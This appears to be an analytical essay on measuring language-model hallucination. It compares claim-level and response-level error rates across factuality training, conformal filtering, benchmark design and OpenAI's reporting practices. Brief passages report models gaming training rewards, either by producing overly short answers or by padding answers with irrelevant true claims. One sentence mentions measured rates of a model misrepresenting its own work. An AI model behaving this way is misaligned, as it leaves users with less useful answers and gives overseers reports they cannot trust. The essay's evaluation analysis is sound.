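| Per biography, before and after training | Precision and relevance reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Whole-answer reward, Qwen3-8B |
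|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 74.1% → 52.9% | 76.2% → 45.8% |
| Supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| Unsupported claims (derived) | about 29 → 17 | 21.2 → 5.0 |

The whole-answer reward removed three quarters of the unsupported claims but added no supported ones, probably because adding a true claim can't raise the reward and adding a doubtful one risks losing it. The reward for precision and relevance removed a smaller share of unsupported claims, but the biographies gained four or five supported ones.

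Training on the whole-answer reward made the model's answers only slightly less useful. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 54.7 to 53.9. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same model on VeriScore's precision instead, the score fell to 42.2, and the model tended to write vaguer answers. This is evidence against rewarding precision alone, but they didn't compare their reward with one that combines precision and relevance.

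The main protection against empty answers was a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In one experiment with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model was rewarded for overly short answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The paper lists 0.001 as the setting for the main 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so the safe value may depend on the model.

Training also taught the 8B model to abstain. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time. The share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from 71% to 27%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%.

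The reward is a response-level measure, but Chen, Asai and colleagues report only claim-level rates for long answers, so their results don't show how many biographies became free of errors. The average biography contained five unsupported claims, so many probably still had at least one.

Rewarding whole answers has two further weaknesses. First, the training method compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, so if they all contain an error, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt's reward. On obscure subjects, the only answers that succeed may be very short. Second, the reward doesn't show which claim was wrong. *FARCA* (2026) identifies this kind of "noisy factual credit assignment" as a key bottleneck and argues that training needs reliable judgements and a way to locate the faulty parts. It reports better factuality with strong reasoning performance.

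### Adding a target for completeness

Li and colleagues reward completeness with a checklist made from the starting model's own answers. They sample eight answers to each question, extract the claims, and keep those that Wikipedia supports, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. The model can already produce everything on the list, so the reward doesn't push it to guess at facts it never learned.

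The factual reward has three parts:

- Checklist recall: the share of items that the answer states correctly.
- Checklist precision: the share stated correctly among the items that the answer either states or contradicts.
- Truthfulness: the average score that a small model gives to all the answer's claims.

If an answer states six of ten items correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its checklist recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its checklist precision is 6/7, or 86%. The reward also includes smaller terms for readability, format and excessive length.

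Li and colleagues tested different weights on Qwen2.5-14B, another open model. The table shows precision and recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, where an answer with 32 supported claims counts as complete. The win rates come from LongFact.

| Reward | Precision | Recall@32 | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
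| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall. Rewarding the checklist alone left precision slightly below its starting value. The combined reward improved precision by 12 points without reducing recall. Its win rate was far higher than the 54.4% in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures aren't comparable because the opponent here was a model without chat training.

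On LongFact, the combined reward probably increased the number of unsupported claims per answer, even though the error rate per claim fell. Recall@64 rose from 61.4% to 77.6%, which implies that supported claims rose from about 39 to 50 per answer, if few answers had more than 64. Precision rose only from 68.5% to 70.4%, so unsupported claims would have risen from about 18 to 21 per answer.

### Deleting doubtful claims after generation

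Filtering leaves the model as it is and removes claims from its finished answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a filter that lets the user choose how often everything left in an answer should be correct. In their tests, GPT-4 did most of the work:

1. It splits an answer into claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of these in which the claim appears.
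3. The program deletes claims that score below a threshold.
4. GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into a new answer.

The calibration step sets the threshold. People label the claims in answers to n sample prompts as true or false. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, which is just above the highest score among its false claims. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of answers allowed to contain an error.

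Suppose nine sample answers need thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the user accepts errors in 20% of answers. The filter uses the eighth-lowest threshold, 0.8, because 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8. If a new prompt is of the same kind as the samples, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions below, between or above the nine known values. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth value, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

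In general, the guarantee is that the response-level error rate will be at most α. It depends on several conditions:

- New prompts must resemble the sample prompts. Calibration on famous people doesn't cover questions about obscure ones.
- The labels must be right, and merging must not add or change any claims.
- The guarantee is an average over prompts. If half the prompts are about famous people, 95% of those answers could be correct and only 65% of the rest, for an average of 80%.
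- It is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 prompts in half for calibration and testing, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't determine how much text will remain. On biographies, the filter raised the share of answers without errors from about 25% to 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims.

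Many of the deleted claims are true. In the ten-claim draft, keeping the five surest claims and one of the 90% claims gives an 86% chance of no error. Keeping a second 90% claim lowers the chance to 77%. To reach 80%, a filter would therefore have to delete the other four claims, and on average three of those would be true.

Deleting claims can also break an argument. When GPT-4 added powers of the imaginary number i, it got one of three terms wrong, and so got the wrong total. The filtered answer kept correct steps for the other two terms, but these don't solve the problem. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto consider an output factual if each retained claim is true on its own, but that standard suits a biography better than a proof.

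### Limiting the share of false claims instead

A less demanding filter could limit the expected share of false claims. With a limit of 5%, it could keep eight of the draft's ten claims, because on average 4.4% of those eight would be false. But the chance that all eight are true would be only 69%.

A 20% limit on the share of answers containing an error would allow every claim in a fifth of answers to be false. If each answer makes 20 claims, every answer could contain one false claim and the model would still meet a 5% limit on the share of false claims.

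Conformal risk control, a related technique, sets a threshold that limits an average loss such as this share. For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard version chooses a threshold at which:

(n × average loss on the samples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 sample answers and a limit of 5%, the average share of false claims in the samples must be at most 4.04%. This version assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The share of false claims can break that assumption, because deleting a true claim makes the remaining false ones a larger share of the answer.

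Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version of their method that falls between the two, guaranteeing with a chosen probability that at least a certain fraction of an answer's claims are correct. If at least 80% of answers have at least 90% correct claims, the average share of false claims per answer could still be as high as 28% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%), because the guarantee allows the other 20% of answers to be entirely false. They found that this version retained only slightly more text than the original.

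### When the permitted claims are known

Both error rates are easier to measure when a model receives a list of claims and may use nothing else. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests models this way on eight tasks. In six of them, such as writing a biography, the model must include every claim on the list. In the other two, answering from a document and summarizing a news article, it can select the relevant claims. Any claim in the answer that the list doesn't support counts as an error, so the test measures faithfulness to the list, not truth.

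He and colleagues emphasize that leading models failed in over 70% of outputs. That figure comes from the first six tasks and counts both omissions and additions as failures. The two selective tasks give a cleaner response-level error rate, because leaving out a claim doesn't count against the model.

| Model | Claim-level error rate | Response-level error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 63.3% |
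| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.8% | 32.3% |
| PIC-LM, first training stage | 12.4% | 42.2% |
| PIC-LM, both stages | 6.7% | 47.1% |

He and colleagues made PIC-LM by training Llama 3.1 8B for this task in two stages. In the first, the model learned from answers that closely matched their lists. In the second, it learned to prefer an answer that matched the list over one that matched a longer or shorter version of the list. The second stage nearly halved the error rate per claim but raised the share of answers containing an error by 5 percentage points.

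The opposite movements come from the news summaries. Their claim-level error rate fell from 6.0% to 3.2%, while the share with an unsupported claim rose from 30.5% to 50.7%. (The second figure doesn't fit the published average for the two tasks, which implies 43.5%, but the share rose either way.)

Longer summaries probably explain this. PIC-LM had trouble keeping to the limit of 20 to 25 words, as He and colleagues noticed, and the error rates also suggest that its summaries ran long. After the second stage, about 6% to 7% of the claims in a flawed summary were unsupported on average. Each flawed summary has at least one unsupported claim, so these summaries must have averaged at least 14 claims, which is hard to fit into 25 words. In flawed summaries from the first stage, about 20% of claims were unsupported, which could mean one unsupported claim out of five.

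An answer can score perfectly on both measures and still not be useful. He and colleagues scored answers that copied out the list of claims. These contain no errors or omissions, but a grading model gave them an average of 2.0 out of 5 for following the user's instructions, compared with 3.9 for PIC-LM's answers.

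## Choosing the test prompts and the headline figure

Both error rates depend heavily on the prompts in the test. A model makes few false claims when people ask it to polish emails, but may make many when they ask hard questions about tax law. A developer has to choose both the prompts and which result to publicize, and together these choices can make the same model look much better or worse.

### Four kinds of prompt

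Apart from public benchmarks, OpenAI has measured both rates on four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt set | How OpenAI describes it | What it is good for estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Representative traffic | Prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations | How often users encounter errors |
| Factuality-heavy | Prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts | How often people who ask for facts get errors |
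| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | How often errors occur where they could do most harm |
| User-flagged | Conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error | Whether a new model still fails where older ones did |

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on representative traffic in 2025. The other three sets appear together in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster model for everyday ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI warns that those results don't show how common errors are in ordinary use, because it selected prompts on which models are most likely to hallucinate.

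Testing a model on prompts that call for many facts, instead of a representative sample of its traffic, can raise the share of answers containing an error even if the model's claims are just as accurate. Suppose half of all conversations are requests such as rewriting an email, which the model answers without making any factual claims. Those answers can't contain a factual error, so including them halves the share of answers with an error. They add no claims, so the pooled error rate per claim stays the same.

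Harder prompts usually raise both rates, but by different factors. Suppose 90% of a model's responses answer everyday questions, with 5 claims each, 1% of them false. The other 10% answer hard questions, with 20 claims each, 6% of them false. If errors are independent, 2.5% of all claims are false and 11.5% of all responses contain an error. Testing only the hard questions would raise the claim-level rate to 6%, a factor of 2.4, and the response-level rate to 71%, a factor of 6.2.

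The size of an improvement can depend on the prompts too. OpenAI reported that factual error rates for GPT-5.6 Luna fell about twice as much on the high-stakes prompts as on the other two sets, and it could have advertised either figure.

Even prompt sets with similar descriptions can give very different results. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. The news site Aigazine gives figures from the later system card for GPT-5.2, which also used prompts meant to mirror real ChatGPT conversations. The claim-level rate was lower, at 1.1%, but the response-level rate was higher, at 7.3%, for GPT-5 Thinking, which appears to be the same model.

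A new sample of prompts, a new grader or a new way of extracting claims could explain this. Claim extraction probably played a part. In the 2025 test, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. With that many claims, an error rate of 1.1% means about 0.08 false claims per response on average. For 7.3% of responses to contain a major error, there must be at least 0.073 major errors per response on average, so nearly all the false claims would have to be major. The later grader therefore probably found more claims in each response.

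### Prompts on which an earlier model failed

User-flagged conversations help a developer check whether it has fixed known problems, but they favour other models over the one that made the errors. If two models are equally reliable overall but have different weak subjects, a test built from one model's flagged conversations will tend to make that model look less reliable.

| Prompts | Chance of an error in the old model's response | Chance of an error in the new model's response |
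|---|---|---|
| 100 about sport | 80% | 20% |
| 100 about law | 20% | 80% |
| 800 about other subjects | 5% | 5% |
| All 1,000 | 14% | 14% |

If users flag every flawed response from the old model, the test will have 140 prompts: 80 about sport, 20 about law and 40 about other subjects. The new model will make an error on about 34 of them (16 about sport, 16 about law and 2 about other subjects). The old model's 140 recorded responses all contain an error, so the new model appears to be 76% better.

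Part of that gap is luck, because the old model wouldn't repeat every error. If the developer runs the old model again on the same prompts, it will make an error on about 70 of them, and the apparent improvement will shrink to 51%. A developer who compares the new model only with recorded failures will overstate the improvement.

The remaining 51% isn't a general improvement either, because the test has four prompts about sport for every one about law, the new model's weak subject. Running the models again can't correct this imbalance, but adding the 140 conversations in which users would flag the new model would, since each model would then make an error on 104 of 280 prompts. Those conversations don't exist before release, so a launch announcement needs a random sample of ordinary prompts.

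OpenAI appears to sample older models afresh, since it takes its comparison values from their latest versions. Its safety tests give some idea of how much this matters. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI has a model write new final responses for past ChatGPT conversations. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the simulation, so the method's flaws affect both models.

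OpenAI also compared simulated GPT-5.5 responses with the model's actual ones. The median difference was a factor of 1.2 for rates of disallowed content and 1.5 for rates of misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting the work it had done. Some of this difference is noise, but a factor of 1.5 is enough to hide a 23% improvement or create the appearance of one. Comparing a new model's simulated answers with an old model's recorded ones would therefore be risky.

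The same method could estimate factual error rates in ordinary use before a model is released. OpenAI already uses it for a category it calls "fabricated facts", but with less confidence than for other categories. It reports that this grader has lower precision, and in April it suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms.

### How much of a difference is chance

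A test with 500 responses of 20 claims each has 10,000 claims. These aren't 10,000 independent observations, because false claims cluster in the same responses. If e is the claim-level error rate and ρ is the correlation between any two claims in a response, the variance of the number of false claims in a response is:

n × e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent claims. The bracket is larger than 1 because each claim has a covariance of ρ × e(1 − e) with each of the other n − 1 claims. Survey statisticians call the bracketed factor the design effect. With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 10,000 claims give the same precision as about 2,100 independent ones.

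Treating claims as independent can make an improvement look more convincing than it is. Suppose 5% of an old model's claims are false and 3.85% of a new model's are, a fall of 23%, and each model answers a separate set of 500 prompts. If the developer assumes independence, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. With a variance that accounts for the dependence between claims, the interval is −0.1 to 2.4 points, so the developer can't rule out that the error rate stayed the same.

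A developer who wants a narrower interval needs more prompts, because longer responses barely help. With a correlation of 0.2, a 20-claim response gives as much information as 4.2 independent claims, a 100-claim response as much as 4.8, and no response can give more than 5. Even a weak correlation matters when responses are long. Kimi K3's financial answers have 73 claims each and a correlation of up to 0.09, so the variance could be about 7.5 times what it would be if the claims were independent.

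Developers can calculate a suitable interval without estimating the correlation by using a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw responses at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Divide the false claims in this new sample by all its claims.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw takes a whole response with all its claims, so the method accounts for clustering. If the model answered each prompt several times, the developer should draw prompts instead, because answers to the same prompt tend to share errors. When two models answer the same prompts, each draw should include both models' answers.

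The response-level rate is simpler because each response counts once. McNemar's test is a standard choice for comparing two models on the same prompts, and it uses only the prompts on which exactly one model made an error. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes an error on 500 of 1,000 prompts and GPT-5.5 on 485, a relative fall of 3%. If GPT-5.4 alone made an error on 100 prompts and GPT-5.5 alone on 85, two equally reliable models would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

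OpenAI used McNemar's test for GPT-5.5 Instant's results on disallowed content but didn't name a test for that model's factual errors. Three months later, OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol's factual improvements statistically significant, again without naming the test, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI treated claims in the same response as independent.

### What OpenAI has reported since GPT-5

The table shows what OpenAI has published about errors on ChatGPT-style prompts in seven releases.

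| Release | Prompts | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate | Repetition of flagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative traffic | Yes | Major errors only | No |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | User-flagged | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged, high-stakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | User-flagged | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 update for ChatGPT, August 2026 | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged, high-stakes | Yes | Yes | No |
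| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | User-flagged | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 22, 2026 | User-flagged | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI left out the claim-level rate in July, included it in August, and left it out again in September. The hallucination sections of these cards give no reason for the changes. An appendix OpenAI added on September 29, about always-on agents that run on Astra, gives no hallucination rates.

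The missing per-claim error rate matters most for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI reports that they make "substantially fewer factual errors" than the GPT-5.6 models they follow, but their answers on HealthBench were about 45% and 35% shorter, respectively. Suppose half of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses contained an error and errors are independent. If GPT-6 Sol made 45% fewer claims with the same accuracy per claim, 32% of its responses would contain an error. The share of responses with an error would fall by 37% without any improvement in the accuracy of each claim.

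A claim-level rate would show how much of the real improvement came from accuracy. GPT-6 Sol, whose answers were shorter, also scored 3.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on length-adjusted HealthBench, and OpenAI links the drop to answers that covered fewer of the required details. Length is a less likely explanation for Astra's improvement, since its HealthBench answers averaged 1,760 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,764.

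The choice of comparison model can change the headline figure as much as the choice of measure. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5. In August, it reported that an updated Sol achieved a reduction of roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The update may have helped, and the prompts were partly different, but GPT-5.5 Instant probably also made more errors than GPT-5.5.

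Aigazine reports that hallucinations fell by "roughly 30 to 40 percent" with GPT-5.2. Based on the rates it lists, the share of false claims fell by 27% compared with GPT-5 and 47% compared with GPT-5.1. The share of responses with a major error fell by 21% and 34%, respectively. Only the 34% drop is within the reported range.

OpenAI has also switched between the two measures in the figures it publicizes. The Verge (2026) reported that OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5 Instant with two claim-level results: 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations. In August, OpenAI publicized a figure for whole responses instead. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that in OpenAI's own evaluation, responses containing an error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

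GPT-5.5 Instant's HealthBench answers were 11% longer than its predecessor's, while the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also promises "more focused answers". Both times, the publicized figure was the one the change in length would tend to favour. This may be a coincidence, but a developer who chooses the headline measure after seeing the results can always pick the more flattering one. It would be better to choose the measure beforehand.

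Readers can easily mistake one measure for the other. Van Weelie also describes the 68% fall in the share of responses containing an error as "fewer factual errors", but the number of errors may have fallen by a different amount. Suppose 17 of an old model's 100 responses contain one error each and 8 contain six each, for 65 errors in total. If a new model avoids only the 17 single errors, the share of responses containing an error falls by 68%, from 25% to 8%, but the number of errors falls by only 26%, from 65 to 48.

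### The case for a response-level headline

The argument for publicizing the share of responses that contain an error has three premises:

1. The user relies on the whole answer.
2. The user can't see which of its claims are false.
3. A single false claim is enough to make relying on the answer a mistake.

If all three are true, the user mainly needs to know how likely an answer is to contain an error.

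People often rely on only part of an answer. Someone who asks about a medicine may need the dose and skip the drug's history. If 5% of claims are false, a person who acts on one randomly chosen claim from a 20-claim answer has a 5% chance of acting on a false one. The share of such answers containing an error, 64% if errors are independent, greatly overstates that person's risk.

Users can also sometimes spot false claims. A model may help them by linking each claim to a source or marking the ones it is unsure of, and an expert will notice some errors without help. I don't think this defeats the argument.

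Links help only the people who open them, and the most harmful errors are often plausible. The share of answers containing an error is less useful to someone who checks every claim anyway, because the amount of checking depends on the number of claims.

The third premise is the weakest, because many errors are minor. Counting only major errors makes it more plausible, but the headline figure then depends on how the developer defines "major".

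### The case for a claim-level headline

The argument for publicizing the share of claims that are false also has three premises:

1. A fuller answer is more useful because it contains more true claims.
2. A headline figure shouldn't penalize a model for those extra true claims.
3. The claim-level rate doesn't penalize them, because it stays the same when a model makes more claims of equal accuracy.

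Extra true claims are useful only if the user wants them. Someone who asks for a date may not want a biography, and models trained on claim-level scores have learned to add true but irrelevant statements.

The second premise does not account for the false claims that come with the true ones. At a constant error rate per claim, an answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error, which is a real drawback for someone who relies on all of it. The premise is more convincing when the headline figure is meant to compare the accuracy of two models than when it is meant to warn users.

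The third premise is true as arithmetic, but added claims rarely have the same accuracy as the rest. Adding obvious truths lowers the error rate per claim, while adding obscure details tends to raise it, as it did in GPT-4o's longer biographies. A model can therefore look worse for giving a fuller answer, even if most of the added claims are true and useful.

### A legal brief and a reading list

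Both headline figures answer the same question for different users: how likely is it that at least one of the claims a person relies on is false? If the person relies on k randomly chosen claims and errors are independent, the chance is:

1 − (1 − e)^k

This is the claim-level rate when k = 1 and the response-level rate when k is the number of claims in the answer. The table compares a model that makes 20 claims, 3% of them false, with a model that makes 40 claims, 2% of them false.

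| Claims the user relies on | 20 claims, 3% false | 40 claims, 2% false |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Three | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| All of them | 45.6% | 55.4% |

A lawyer who files a brief relies on all of it, because one invented case can discredit the rest, and the judge and opposing lawyers will be looking for mistakes. The response-level rate suits this use, and the model that makes 20 claims does better on it. Neither model is close to safe to use unchecked, though, and a lawyer who checks every claim has twice as much work with the longer brief.

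The premises don't fit even this example perfectly. A wrong page number is less serious than a false account of what a court decided, so major errors should be counted separately. A lawyer can also lose a case with an error-free brief that omits the most important precedent. If the extra claims in the longer brief include that precedent, they could be worth the additional checking.

Each title in a list of reading suggestions is useful independently of the others. If one of the books doesn't exist, the reader spends a minute searching for it and moves on to the next. Someone who looks up three titles has a 5.9% chance of finding a false one on the longer list and an 8.7% chance on the shorter one. The model that wrote the longer list is therefore better for this reader, as its lower claim-level error rate indicates, even though its response-level rate is higher.

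The choice of headline figure also depends on how people use the document. If a teacher prints the reading list as a syllabus without checking it, every false title will reach the students, so the response-level rate is the relevant one. If a lawyer uses the brief only to find three cases worth reading, the claim-level rate is more useful.

A developer can't know how each user will rely on an answer, so it makes sense to publish both rates with the number of claims per response. One sentence is enough, for example: "On 1,000 factuality-heavy prompts, 4.0% of claims were false (95% interval 3.5% to 4.5%) and 30% of responses contained an error (27% to 33%), with an average of 14 claims per response." If the claim-level rate is pooled, a reader can work out that the average response contains 0.56 false claims, and that a response with any errors contains 1.9 on average.
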